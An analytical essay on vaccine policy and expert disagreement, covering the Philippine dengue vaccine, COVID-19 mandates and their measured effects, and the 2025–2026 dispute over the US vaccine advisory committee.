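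The officials' earlier certainty added to the damage. The consent rule gave parents a choice, but it was of limited use if they did not know what the experts disagreed about. The department's checklist required health workers to ask about fever, recent vaccines and pregnancy, among other things, before each injection, but it did not mention past dengue. Asking about past dengue would have missed many children who had been infected, since most infections cause few or no symptoms, but it would have alerted parents that past infection might matter.

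### Whether to publish expert disagreement

*Expertise, Disagreement, and Trust in Vaccine Science and Policy* (2025) uses the Philippine programme as an example to argue that minority expert views should be made public. Recommending a vaccine means accepting a risk as well as assessing it, so experts should disclose how they weighed a rare harm against the benefits lost by waiting. If they present their advice as settled science and the minority turns out to be right, the public has reason to doubt their other advice too.

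The argument borrows from the ethics of medical trials. On one view, a trial is acceptable as long as a reasonable minority of experts disagrees with the majority about which treatment is better. By the same reasoning, a government could strongly recommend a vaccine to people who clearly benefit, but hold back and collect more data for groups about whom a reasonable minority has doubts. Dissenters also need protection, since experts who fear being shunned may keep quiet and make a consensus look firmer than it is.

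It is hard to decide which minority views are reasonable. A few doctors also reject the measles vaccine, and giving their views official standing would mislead parents. One workable test is whether dissenters make a specific claim that new data could confirm or refute. Dans, Dans and colleagues did so in *Controversy and debate on dengue vaccine series*. They argued that the vaccine's apparent safety from age nine came from an analysis chosen after the trial, that the cut-off had no biological basis, and that past infection was a more likely explanation than age. They asked for close monitoring and parents' informed consent.

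*The Impact of the Newly Licensed Dengue Vaccine in Endemic Countries*, published in December 2016, pointed to 12 dengue hospitalisations among vaccinated children aged 9 to 11 in the fourth year of the Asian trial, compared with 3 among unvaccinated children. The vaccinated group was twice as large, so equal risk would have produced about 6 hospitalisations among vaccinated children. The numbers were too small to prove harm, but they were a reason to investigate further.

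Critics had already made the Philippine dispute public through newspapers, journals and social media. The authorities did not respond with measures such as blood-testing a sample of children before vaccination or setting a condition for pausing the programme. They did not even require Sanofi to submit the local safety studies that a new vaccine would usually need.

Halstead had warned about the vaccine since March 2016, but later called the decision to buy it "brave", because officials knew dengue's yearly toll and the revised trial data did not yet exist. This is a fair defence of the launch, but a weaker one of the following year and a half, when the warnings became more specific and health workers kept giving second and third doses to children whose blood nobody had tested.

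## COVID-19 vaccine mandates

In 2021 and 2022 many governments penalised adults who refused a COVID-19 vaccine. Vaccine mandates for adults had been rare since the end of smallpox, and these covered vaccines that had been in use for only about a year. Officials wrote the rules while the virus was mutating and new data kept changing estimates of what the vaccines could do. The Philippine dengue vaccination programme had asked for parents' consent, but Italian teachers and American nurses who refused a COVID-19 vaccine could lose their salaries.

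### Passes, jobs and Austria's general mandate

A vaccination pass is a certificate that people must show to enter places such as restaurants and concerts. Many passes also accepted a recent negative test or proof of recovery, so unvaccinated people could still enter these places, at some expense and trouble. Job mandates make vaccination a condition of employment. Italy introduced one for health workers in April 2021 and extended it to school staff, police and the armed forces that December, according to *An Overview of Strategies to Improve Vaccination Compliance*. General mandates cover everyone in an age group, regardless of job. Italy's applied to people over 50 and Greece's to people over 60, the groups most likely to need hospital care. Austria was the only European country to cover all adults.

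The Austrian government announced its mandate in November 2021, when about a third of the population was not fully vaccinated. Parliament passed it in January 2022 with fines of up to €3,600, and it took effect on 5 February. The law required the government, advised by an expert commission, to keep checking whether the mandate was still proportionate. On 9 March, days before the police were due to start enforcing the mandate, the government suspended it because the Omicron variant caused milder illness. Parliament repealed it that summer, and nobody paid a fine.

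The review clause worked, and quickly compared with the decades the United States took to stop using the oral polio vaccine. But people who got vaccinated in January because of the law saw it suspended in March. Austria's health minister, Johannes Rauch, said in June that the mandate had not persuaded people to get vaccinated and had deepened divisions.

England also withdrew its mandate for health workers. In November 2021 the government told them to get vaccinated by the following April or face redeployment or dismissal. Rahemtoola and Pillai (2025), in *Preparing for the Next Pandemic*, report that the number of unvaccinated National Health Service staff fell from 110,004 in September 2021 to 80,092 in mid-January. Some of those roughly 30,000 people would have been vaccinated anyway. The government expected about 5 per cent of the workforce still to be unvaccinated at the deadline, and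 the professional bodies for nurses, midwives and general practitioners warned against losing them when the service was already understaffed. Ministers revoked the rule in March 2022.

### The US Supreme Court's split decision

The US government has no general power to make people get vaccinated, so the Biden administration relied on laws that Congress had passed for other purposes. On 5 November 2021 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ordered employers with 100 or more workers to require their staff either to get vaccinated or to wear masks and test weekly. The government expected the order to cover 84 million people, according to SCOTUSblog. The health secretary issued a separate rule for staff at hospitals, nursing homes and other facilities that take money from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans. It had no testing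 option but allowed medical and religious exemptions.

On 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked the employer rule by six votes to three and allowed the health-worker rule by five to four. Only Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority both times. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Nixes OSHA Vaccine-Or-Test Mandate But Okays Healthcare Worker Vaccine Mandate* explains that the majority read OSHA's powers as covering "workplace safety standards, not broad public health measures". Because people can also catch COVID-19 at home or at a football match, the majority did not regard it as an occupational hazard in most workplaces. Three justices added that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a question of such importance. In dissent, the three liberal justices answered that the virus spreads in shared indoor spaces, including most workplaces,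 and that it had contributed to more than 11,000 deaths in the previous week.

The health-worker rule survived because Congress had told the secretary to protect patients in facilities that take federal money, and the secretary had found that unvaccinated staff endangered those patients. Bloomberg Law's *Biden Health-Care Vaccine Mandate Survives Supreme Court Appeal* (2022) reports that the rule took effect that April and covered about 10 million people. OSHA withdrew its own rule within two weeks of the ruling.

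Neither decision weakened *Jacobson*, the 1905 ruling that lets states require vaccination. The justices disagreed about who may set the threshold but said little about what it should be.

### When protection against infection faded

The harm-to-others argument for a COVID-19 mandate depends on how well the vaccine stops people from catching and spreading the virus. It did this well at first, but the effect wore off. Nick Andrews and colleagues at the UK Health Security Agency estimated that two doses of the Pfizer vaccine cut the risk of symptomatic Omicron infection by 65.5 per cent two to four weeks after the second dose, but by only 8.8 per cent after 25 weeks. A booster restored protection to 67 per cent, but it fell to about 46 per cent ten weeks later. Protection against severe illness lasted much better. Rahemtoola and Pillai cite evidence that boosters cut hospital admissions and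 deaths from Omicron by around 70 per cent.

Suppose 200 of a hospital's unvaccinated workers would catch the virus during a winter wave. Fresh vaccination would prevent about 131 of those infections, but doses given the previous summer would prevent about 18. The workers would still be much less likely to become seriously ill, but the patients would gain little. (The real gain may be somewhat larger, because a vaccinated person who does get infected may also be infectious for less time.)

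A government could still use the original argument if it required a new dose every few months. Repeated doses are far more intrusive than a school measles requirement, where two injections in childhood give most people lasting protection. A government could also argue that unvaccinated patients fill beds that other people need. Lucie White objects that this kind of reasoning would justify policing what people eat. Her objection is weaker in a pandemic, because the patients arrive within weeks of one another and cancelled operations are easy to trace to them. But the argument about beds holds only while hospitals are under strain, and it applies mainly to old people. It supports the Italian and Greek age-based mandates better than Austria's law, and it barely supports a mandate for university students.

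The change of purpose was clear in France, where from January 2022 the pass no longer accepted negative tests for most venues. Someone who had just tested negative was probably less likely to infect other diners than someone vaccinated six months before, so the new pass made sense mainly as pressure to get vaccinated. President Emmanuel Macron told a newspaper, in cruder words, that he wanted to make life miserable for the unvaccinated. Other leaders had promised too much about the vaccines. President Biden told a television audience in July 2021 that vaccinated people would not get COVID-19, when some already had. Health officials in Manila had made a similar mistake with the dengue vaccine, and people who remembered such promises had a reason to discount later ones.

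### Blood clots and the AstraZeneca age limits

Britain relied heavily on the AstraZeneca vaccine in early 2021. In March, doctors in several countries noticed a rare and dangerous combination of blood clots and low platelet counts in people who had recently received it. By the end of the month, the British medicines regulator had counted 79 cases, 19 of them fatal, after about 20 million doses. On 7 April the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), which advises the government on who should get which vaccine, recommended offering healthy adults under 30 an alternative to AstraZeneca.

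Statisticians at the University of Cambridge had prepared a comparison for the regulator that estimated how many intensive care admissions 100,000 vaccinations would prevent over 16 weeks, and how many cases of the clotting disorder they would cause.

| Age | Intensive care admissions prevented per 100,000 | Clotting cases caused per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
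| 40–49 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 |

These figures assume about two new infections a day per 10,000 people, roughly the British rate that March. At the peak of the winter wave, when the rate was ten times higher, vaccinating 100,000 people in their twenties would have prevented 6.9 admissions. The benefit and harm of vaccinating that age group balance at about three infections a day per 10,000, so the age limit that was right in April could have been wrong in January.

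The table leaves out any protection the vaccine gave to other people. It also compares vaccination with no vaccination, whereas young Britons could instead wait a short time for a Pfizer or Moderna dose. The committee could therefore remove most of the harm with little loss of protection, much as exempting the children does in the invented example. A country with only this vaccine might reasonably have kept using it at every age.

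Within a month the estimated risk had more than doubled, from about four cases per million doses to more than ten per million first doses, partly because doctors had learned what to look for. On 7 May the committee raised the age limit to 40. Other countries had similar reports but set different limits. France chose 55, Germany 60, and Australia 50 and then 60, while Denmark stopped using the vaccine. Infection rates and supplies of other vaccines explain part of the variation. Australia, for example, had hardly any virus at the time. But France and Germany were both in the middle of a wave, and their limits were partly judgements about how much vaccine injury the public would accept.

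### Heart inflammation and the value of another dose

The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines carry a different rare risk, myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle). It mostly affects young men in the days after a second dose. Patients are usually hospitalized, but most recover quickly. Two official bodies weighed this risk within three months of each other and got very different results.

| Body and date | Group and dose | Hospital admissions prevented per million doses | Heart inflammation cases per million doses |
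|---|---|---|---|
| US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), June 2021 | Males aged 12–29, second dose | 560 | 39–47 |
| JCVI, September 2021 | Healthy children aged 12–15, first dose | 87 | 3–17 |
| JCVI, September 2021 | Healthy children aged 12–15, second dose | 6 | 12–34 |

The American group was older and included people with other illnesses, who gain most from vaccination. The British figures exclude such people and separate the two doses. In a healthy child, the first dose provides most of the benefit, and the second adds little benefit and more risk. An average over both doses would have hidden this difference, just as airbag totals hid the results for the passenger side.

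The JCVI thought the margin of benefit too small to recommend vaccinating all healthy 12- to 15-year-olds and suggested that ministers consult the UK's chief medical officers. The medical officers recommended a single dose, partly to reduce lost schooling. The two groups counted different benefits but did not dispute the risk assessment.

In the United States, some 300 colleges went further and required students to have a third dose. Kevin Bardosh and colleagues estimated that at least 31,000 previously uninfected young adults would need a booster to prevent one COVID-19 hospitalization over six months. In a manufacturer's booster trial, 3 of 5,055 recipients had a serious adverse event that investigators attributed to the vaccine. At that rate, 31,000 boosters would cause about 18 such events.

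Lam and Nichols (2023), in *Ethics of college vaccine mandates, using reasonable comparisons*, called it unfair to compare serious adverse events with hospitalisations, partly because not every such event puts someone in hospital. Bardosh's team replied in *University-age vaccine mandates* (Høeg, Krug and colleagues, 2024) that the trial's definition of a serious adverse event covered death, hospitalisation, disability and life-threatening events, so the two were similarly severe.

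That reply is fair, but the estimate rests on three people. With so few events, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 4 to about 54 per admission prevented. Even 4 would favour the critics if the vaccine caused all three events, which a trial of that size cannot establish. The trial also enrolled people aged 16 and over, not students specifically. The critics' separate estimate for heart inflammation avoids this problem. It is 1.5 to 4.6 cases in young men for each admission prevented, which is closer to even, though the cases still outnumber the admissions.

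The FDA had authorised boosters as an option for young adults, but the colleges required them for enrolment. A margin this thin is a poor basis for a mandate, particularly when the dose gives classmates only partial protection for a few months. Two of the critics, Martin Makary and Vinay Prasad, later held senior posts at the FDA, and the federal government has since narrowed its COVID-19 vaccine recommendations.

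### Whether the mandates raised uptake

The evidence is strongest for vaccine passes. Canada's ten provinces announced theirs on different dates between early August and late September 2021, so Alexander Karaivanov and colleagues could compare weekly first doses in provinces that had announced a pass with those in provinces that had not yet announced one. The two groups had followed similar trends before the announcements. Afterwards, first doses rose by about 66 per cent on average, starting in the week of the announcement, before restaurants began checking certificates. More than 80 per cent of eligible Canadians already had a first dose, so the increase added only 2.9 percentage points to national coverage by the end of October (plausible range 1.3 to 3.8).

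France, Italy and Germany announced their passes nationally, so researchers could not compare regions with and without an announced pass. Karaivanov's team instead extended the pre-announcement trend and counted the doses above it. Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer built a synthetic control from 19 countries without passes and counted extra doses from 20 days before each pass took effect until 40 days after. *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake* estimated what uptake would have been at the end of 2021 without passes.

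| Country | First-dose uptake at announcement | Karaivanov and colleagues: gain by 31 October, people aged 12 and over | *The effect of COVID certificates*: gain by 31 December, whole population | Mills and Rüttenauer: extra doses per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 53.8% | 8 points | 13.0 points | 127,823 |
| Italy | 61.6% | 12 points | 9.7 points | 66,382 |
| Germany | 62.5% | 4.7 points | 6.2 points | No clear effect |

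The columns differ partly because the last one counts doses, so a person who takes two counts twice. Timing also matters in Germany, where the gain became statistically clear only in late November, when the government extended the pass to workplaces. Mills and Rüttenauer's window had closed long before then. Karaivanov's projection assumes that vaccinations would have kept falling at the same pace. If the fall would have levelled off anyway, his team's figures for all three European countries are too high.

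All three methods put France well ahead of Germany, and France had started with far more people left to persuade. The University of Oxford's *COVID-19 certificates may boost vaccine uptake in countries with below average coverage* (2021) reports a gain of 243,151 doses per million in Israel, 64,952 in Switzerland, and no significant gain in Denmark, where vaccine was short. Many people got vaccinated after the pass was announced but before it took effect. *The barriers, facilitators and association of vaccine certificates on COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, a review, records only 24,753 extra doses per million in Italy after the pass took effect, so well over half of the Italian gain came in the 20 days before. Uptake rose most among people under 30. Rüttenauer thought that passes work on people who have not got round to being vaccinated, and that governments need other methods, such as local vaccine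 drives and discussion, for those who distrust the authorities.

American mandates had less effect. Elijah Neilson and colleagues used synthetic controls to study nine cities that required proof of vaccination in indoor venues, and found no consistent effect on first doses, cases or deaths, according to Pharmacy Times' *US Vaccine Mandates During COVID-19 Did Not Raise Vaccination Rates*. By then most willing residents had already been vaccinated, and people who objected could eat in neighbouring towns. The Mercatus Center's *Indoor Vaccine Mandates in US Cities, Vaccination Behavior, and COVID-19 Outcomes* reports that more than 90 per cent of New York City restaurants had trouble with customers, and that the city dismissed 1,430 of its own workers for refusing vaccination. An earlier analysis of New York by Ezra Cohn and colleagues found a gain, but it covered the pass, cash payments and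 employer mandates together.

State mandates for health workers seem to have had a quick effect. *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers* found that the vaccinated share, which was 84 to 88 per cent beforehand, rose by 2.9 to 6.0 percentage points within four weeks of the announcement. Some of that rise may have come from unvaccinated workers leaving. Abouk, Earle and colleagues (2024), in *Promoting Public Health with Blunt Instruments*, found that the probability of working in health care fell by 6 per cent after a state adopted a mandate. If 85 of 100 workers are vaccinated and six unvaccinated workers leave, the vaccinated share rises to 90 per cent with no new vaccinations. It is unlikely that all the leavers were unvaccinated or left within a month, so departures probably explain only part of the gain. But losing staff may harm patients in other ways, as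 the professional bodies in England feared.

Stephen Rains and Adam Richards reported in 2024 that state mandates made no significant difference to COVID-19 vaccination. They compared weekly vaccination rates in the two months before and after the mandates in 19 states, where the mandates applied to groups such as state employees. According to CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine mandates may have had unintended consequences, researchers say*, they warned that their data could not detect small effects. Any effect was likely to be small. If health workers are one adult in twelve, a six-point rise in their vaccination rate adds half a point to a state's coverage. *Association Between State-Issued COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Vaccine Administration Rates* found a gain of about that size, 0.59 points after eight weeks, in 12 states and the District of Columbia, whose mandates did not allow testing as an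 alternative.

Estimates of how well mandates worked also depend on the comparison group. Many American comparisons set states with mandates against states that banned them, as if the bans had no effect. *How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors* (2026) concludes that governors' orders banning proof-of-vaccination rules increased vaccinations. If so, comparing against those states understates the effect of mandates.

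Few studies measure the effect of vaccine mandates on deaths. McKnight's Senior Living reports Christopher Ruhm's finding that states with vaccine mandates and mask rules had fewer excess deaths from 2020 to 2022. He estimated that if every state had imposed restrictions like those of the ten strictest, the national toll of 1.18 million would have been 10 to 21 per cent lower. This correlation does not separate the effect of vaccine mandates from that of the other rules or of other differences between states.

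### Whether compulsion put people off other vaccines

Rains and Richards's second result attracted more attention. States with mandates had lower uptake of boosters and of flu vaccines for adults and children, all voluntary for most people, than the 22 states that banned mandates. Rains and Richards concluded that the mandates had driven people away from other vaccines, which would be crowding out on a national scale.

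The finding depended on Rains and Richards's decision to adjust for each state's COVID-19 vaccination rate, which a mandate may itself raise. If two states have each vaccinated 70 per cent of adults but only one needed a mandate to do so, that state's residents are probably warier of vaccines in general and will get fewer flu shots too. Comparing the two states therefore makes the mandate appear to reduce flu vaccination even if it had no such effect, a problem statisticians call collider bias.

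Fitzgerald (2024), in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, reran the analysis without that adjustment. All three results reversed, and mandate states had significantly higher uptake of boosters and both flu vaccines. Rains and Richards replied that they needed to account for existing attitudes to vaccines. They added older data on flu vaccination and attitudes to mandates but kept the disputed adjustment, and their original result mostly held. In *Response to “Reply to Fitzgerald”* (2024), Fitzgerald used their new data without the adjustment, and the signs of the estimates reversed again.

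Fitzgerald has the stronger argument, because the older data serve the purpose that Rains and Richards intended the COVID-19 rate to serve. But he does not claim that mandates encouraged people to get flu shots. States that adopted mandates had more willing populations to begin with, and his comparison cannot separate the effect of mandates from that existing willingness. The American state data therefore cannot establish whether crowding out occurred.

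#### What Germans said they would do

The best evidence on attitudes comes from Germany. The economist Katrin Schmelz began surveying Germans in spring 2020 and warned in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies* (2020) that compulsion might make people less willing to comply voluntarily, especially if they distrusted the government. People who had lived under state coercion in East Germany minded enforcement less than West Germans did. Schmelz and Samuel Bowles then surveyed the same 2,018 people three times, ending in May 2021. Each time they asked how far people would agree to be vaccinated if it was voluntary and if the government made it compulsory.

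Schmelz and Bowles (2022), in *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, report that opposition to voluntary vaccination fell from 20 per cent in the first survey to 12 per cent in the last. Opposition to compulsory vaccination rose from 29 per cent to 43 and then fell to 32. Only 3.3 per cent opposed voluntary vaccination in all three surveys, while 16.5 per cent opposed compulsory vaccination in all three. Three-quarters of the latter group were willing to be vaccinated voluntarily in at least one survey. An early mandate might have turned these people into settled opponents.

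By the summer of 2021, the harm from a mandate looked smaller. Survey answers suggested that, among people still opposed or undecided, a mandate would win over about as many as it alienated. Schmelz and Bowles worried more about people who had chosen to get vaccinated early and might resent being required to get boosters.

The researchers deliberately asked whether people would agree with being vaccinated, not whether they would obey, because someone can resent a rule and still comply with it. The answers about voluntary vaccination proved accurate. In May, 73 per cent of respondents were willing or already vaccinated, and by late July 73 per cent of German adults had had a dose. No one could test the answers about compulsory vaccination this way, because the German parliament rejected a general mandate in April 2022.

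Where governments imposed rules, people complied more than their stated attitudes suggested. Some people had told researchers that a pass would make them less likely to get vaccinated, but uptake in France and Italy rose within days. Rahemtoola and Pillai surveyed staff at a single Manchester hospital during one week in April 2022. Of the 162 who answered, 99 per cent had had two doses, but only 52.5 per cent supported the mandate and 65 per cent were glad that ministers had dropped it.

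#### Choices about the next vaccine

Compliance with a mandate does not show whether compulsion puts people off later vaccines. Cornelia Betsch and Robert Böhm tested this directly in a game, in which compulsion cut uptake of a second, voluntary vaccine by 39 per cent among players with negative attitudes to vaccination. It also made those players angrier, which supports the researchers' explanation. But they ran the game years before the pandemic, with invented diseases, and nobody has shown an effect of similar size in real clinics. *Reactance revisited* asked 973 Germans a similar question in December 2020 but measured only their feelings about losing the choice.

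*Delay discounting predicts COVID-19 vaccine booster willingness* (Halilova, Fynes‑Clinton and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,547 vaccinated people, recruited online in 13 countries in the summer of 2022. About 19 per cent would refuse another dose. Of those who gave a reason, 53 per cent thought it unnecessary and 24 per cent cited mistrust, which in about three-quarters of cases was mistrust of vaccines. Only 1.5 per cent named the government. If resentment of mandates had been the main cause of booster refusal, more people should have named it. But the sample was young, averaging 31, and people do not always know or admit why they refuse.

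American focus groups provide the clearest accounts of mandates reducing trust. In *I Would Never Push a Vaccine on You*, several people who got the vaccine only because their employer required it said the pressure had made them lose trust in the government. One parent began to doubt the childhood vaccines that the school had always required. Focus groups can show that some people reacted this way, but not how many.

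Defenders of mandates reply that the benefits have been measured, while the harms are mostly conjecture. *Coercion and Its Discontents* argues that mandates work, and work faster than persuasion, which takes years and may achieve little. It adds that without mandates, some people free-ride on the protection others provide by getting vaccinated. Mello (2022) points to the success of school vaccine requirements and says it had already led California, Louisiana and the District of Columbia to adopt COVID-19 requirements for schoolchildren. All three later dropped them. The success of school requirements is weaker support for mandating a vaccine whose effect on transmission fades within months, and that fading also weakens the free-rider argument.

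In *Incomplete assessments* (2026), Bavli, Sutton and colleagues think health authorities lost trust by not openly weighing the harms of their policies. They read the *Lancet* commission on the pandemic and 25 articles in the *BMJ*'s reviews of the British, Canadian and American responses. References to harm from the policies made up less than 1 per cent of the *BMJ* text. This is a fair criticism of the reviews, but Bavli and colleagues did not measure trust, and one of the four authors is Bardosh, who led the attack on college boosters.

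They also link the loss of trust to the recent rise in childhood vaccination exemptions, but call for more research on the connection. The timing fits, since American kindergarten vaccination coverage has fallen nearly every year since the pandemic. But coverage has also fallen steeply in Florida, which banned most COVID-19 vaccine mandates in 2021. Measles coverage there fell from about 93 per cent before the pandemic to below 90.

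## The United States vaccine advisory committee, 2025–2026

American states decide which vaccines children need for school, but for decades nearly all of them took their medical advice from one federal panel, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). Its outside experts have advised the CDC since 1964. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed every member and began appointing his own. In March 2026 a federal judge suspended most of the replacements, and the committee has not met since.

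### From a committee vote to a free vaccine

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a vaccine, and the committee then advises on who should get it. Its work groups review the evidence and bring proposals to the full committee. Members weigh benefits and harms alongside cost, fairness and practicality, and vote in public. The CDC director then adopts, changes or rejects their recommendation, and the CDC updates the national immunisation schedule.

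Federal law does not require parents to follow the schedule, and states can require more or fewer vaccines for school than the CDC recommends. The schedule matters because other laws refer to it. *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026), a Justice Department filing, lists the main laws that do. The Affordable Care Act makes private insurers pay in full for vaccines the committee recommends. Medicaid has to cover them too, and veterans' benefits follow the schedule. The Vaccines for Children programme, through which the federal government buys vaccines for about half of American children, uses a list that the committee draws up.

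Some states also tie insurance rules or pharmacists' powers to the committee's advice, so a federal delay can limit local access to vaccines. In September 2025 the pharmacy chain CVS required a doctor's prescription for that season's COVID-19 vaccine, or did not offer it, in more than a dozen states because the committee had not yet recommended it.

Recommendations come in two main grades. If a vaccine is "routine", the doctor gives it unless there is a reason not to. Under "shared clinical decision-making", the doctor and family decide case by case, with no default. Before 2025, the CDC had used this second grade for only four vaccines. Insurers have to pay for both, so a downgrade does not by itself cost a family anything, but it takes up a doctor's time and removes the default. Defaults matter because people tend to stick with them, as Justice White argued about automatic seat belts.

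### The 2021 booster decision

CDC directors had overruled the committee before Kennedy arrived. In August 2021 the Biden administration announced that Americans would start getting COVID-19 boosters in the week of 20 September, before either the FDA or the committee had finished reviewing the data. The committee then backed boosters for older people and those with certain illnesses, but voted nine to six against offering them to younger adults whose jobs exposed them to the virus. Rochelle Walensky, the CDC director, adopted the rest of its advice but included those workers, for whom the FDA had already authorised boosters.

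Walensky was entitled to do this because the committee only advises. She acted after a public vote, so anyone could see the disagreement and her reasons. But the president had already named a date. When a director sides with the White House against her experts, even on a close question, it becomes harder to argue later that politicians should leave such questions to experts.

### Kennedy's committee

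Kennedy, a lawyer who had campaigned against vaccines for years, took office in February 2025. On 27 May, without consulting the committee, he told the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccination for pregnant women and healthy children. On 9 June he dismissed all 17 members.

Kennedy said he wanted to restore public trust in vaccines. California Insider's *Judge Blocks Appointees to RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel* quotes his promise that the committee would no longer be "a rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas". His department said that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, and that without dismissals President Trump could not have chosen a majority until 2028.

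The charge about industry money was out of date. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found from members' own disclosures that the share reporting a conflict of interest fell from about 43 per cent in 2000 to 5 per cent in 2024. The argument about elections is stronger. Justice Rehnquist thought a change of government was reason enough for an agency to reassess costs and benefits, and voters had chosen a president who promised Kennedy a large role in health policy. But members serve staggered terms to slow that kind of change, and Kennedy dismissed them all in one day.

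Two days later Kennedy named eight replacements, and he added others in September and January. In August his department barred medical society representatives from the committee's work groups, calling the societies special interests. That month the White House dismissed the CDC director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after she was sworn in. Monarez told the Senate that Kennedy had demanded she approve the committee's recommendations in advance, whatever the evidence. Kennedy denied it. If Monarez is right, his demand would have removed the director's independent check on a committee he had just chosen.

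The new members made three changes that were later challenged in court. In June 2025 they voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative that few American flu vaccines still used. In September they changed COVID-19 vaccination for adults and children from a routine recommendation to an individual decision. In December they voted eight to three to do the same for hepatitis B vaccination, including the birth dose, for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus.

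About nine in ten babies infected with hepatitis B at birth develop a lifelong infection, which can lead to liver cancer. The risk is much smaller for a baby whose mother has tested negative, and Denmark and several other European countries vaccinate at birth only the babies of infected mothers. American doctors who favour vaccinating every newborn say that testing misses some infected mothers, that babies can catch the virus from other people at home, and that the vaccine is very safe. Reasonable experts could disagree on this question, so it matters a good deal who voted on it and how they were chosen.

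### The January 2026 schedule

On 5 December 2025, the day of the hepatitis B vote, Trump told the health department to compare the American schedule with those of other rich countries and align it with theirs. One month later the acting CDC director, Jim O'Neill, cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11.

The vaccines against measles, mumps, rubella, polio, diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough, Hib, pneumococcal disease, HPV and chickenpox stayed routine. O'Neill moved those against flu, COVID-19, rotavirus, hepatitis A and B and meningococcal disease to individual decision, high-risk groups only, or a mix of the two. Florida's plan to drop four vaccines from its school list went further in one respect, because three of them (Hib, chickenpox and pneumococcal disease) were still routine on the shortened federal schedule.

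O'Neill took advice from the heads of the National Institutes of Health, the Medicare and Medicaid agency and the FDA, without consulting even Kennedy's committee. The FDA head, Martin Makary, was one of the critics of college booster mandates.

A shorter schedule is not wrong in itself. European countries set different age limits for the AstraZeneca vaccine on much the same evidence. The government's lawyers told the court that the aim was to raise trust in vaccines and so increase uptake of those everybody agrees on, such as the measles vaccine.

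A threshold taken from another country depends on that country's conditions. *Trump Attempts To EO America Into Mimicking Denmark's Vaccination Schedules* (Geigner, 2026) is openly hostile to the change, but relays a fair objection from a Danish official. Denmark has free health care for everyone, fewer serious cases of the diseases it does not vaccinate against, and a public that largely trusts the state. The parents of an American child with rotavirus may put off going to hospital because of the bill. Unlike the British figures on AstraZeneca, a comparison of national schedules also does not show how benefit compares with harm at each age.

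| Decision | Who made it | Committee's part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosters for exposed workers, September 2021 | Walensky | Voted against, 9–6 | Took effect |
| COVID-19 vaccine for healthy children and pregnant women, May 2025 | Kennedy | None | Judge declined to suspend it |
| Thimerosal, COVID-19 and hepatitis B changes, June–December 2025 | New committee, then the CDC | Voted in favour | Suspended, March 2026 |
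| Cut from 17 routine vaccinations to 11, January 2026 | O'Neill, after Trump's instruction | None | Suspended, March 2026 |

### What the judge decided

The American Academy of Pediatrics, the Infectious Diseases Society of America and other medical groups sued in July 2025. On 16 March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy, a Biden appointee in Massachusetts, granted most of their requests pending a full trial.

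On the January schedule, Murphy reasoned that Congress had written the committee into the laws on private insurance, Medicaid, veterans' care and free children's vaccines, and that those references would mean nothing if the director could change the schedule without consulting the committee. He added that even if the law did not require consultation, the CDC had followed the practice for decades and had given no reason for dropping it except the president's instruction. He relied on *State Farm*, the 1983 airbag case, for that point. He also cited the Supreme Court's 2022 ruling against the vaccine-or-test rule for large employers to support the principle that an agency may not act unlawfully even for a good end.

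The government had argued that the schedule was advice with no legal effect. In response, Murphy cited the insurance laws and Kennedy's August 2025 warning to doctors that the 1986 law shielding them from most vaccine lawsuits would not protect them if they followed the paediatricians' schedule where it differed from the CDC's. The government also argued that courts had no standard for reviewing vaccine advice. When Murphy asked whether a judge could review a CDC policy of sponsoring lunches at which people caught measles, the government's lawyer said no.

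Murphy's ruling shut down the committee because of its membership. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires such panels to be "fairly balanced" in viewpoint and in the work they have to do, and the committee's charter calls for members with knowledge of vaccines or immunisation. Of the 13 members whose appointments were in dispute, Murphy found that six had no evident expertise in vaccines, among them a psychiatrist, an emergency doctor and a transplant surgeon. Three more had too little. One of those three was a professor of operations management whose only two papers on vaccines had come out a few months before his appointment. Another, Robert Malone, had worked on early mRNA technology more than thirty years ago. Murphy did not doubt these members' ability in their own fields, but called them "distinctly unqualified" to serve on the committee.

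He thought the way Kennedy had chosen the members supported the same conclusion. Selection used to take about two years, with an open call for candidates, references, conflict-of-interest forms and a review by a steering committee. Kennedy had been in office less than four months when he named his first members, and his department never published the usual notice inviting nominations.

The medical groups' victory was partial. Murphy refused to suspend Kennedy's May 2025 order on COVID-19 vaccines because later changes had probably superseded it. He found irreparable harm but called the question close, and he based the finding mainly on the unpaid hours that doctors and their societies were spending explaining the new advice. The plaintiffs never challenged the dismissal of the original 17 members, so no ruling in this case will reinstate them.

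Murphy also left open whether a director must follow the committee's advice or only hear it. Under his reasoning, Walensky's override, which came after a vote, might well be lawful, but O'Neill's memo is not.

### The government's case against the order

The government has appealed against the suspension of 13 appointments, but not against the suspension of the January schedule or the votes. In *Reply Brief for Federal Defendants-Appellants*, Woodward and Zorn (2026) make an argument that does not depend on whether Kennedy chose the appointees well.

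Federal courts review "agency action", which the Administrative Procedure Act defines as a rule, order, licence, sanction or something equivalent. Woodward and Zorn say that appointing someone to an advisory panel is none of these, because nobody's rights change until the member deliberates, a majority votes and the director adopts the result. They argue that if the director adopts bad advice from a badly chosen committee, a court can strike down the adoption. They cite the January schedule as proof that the membership harmed nobody, since O'Neill had ignored the committee.

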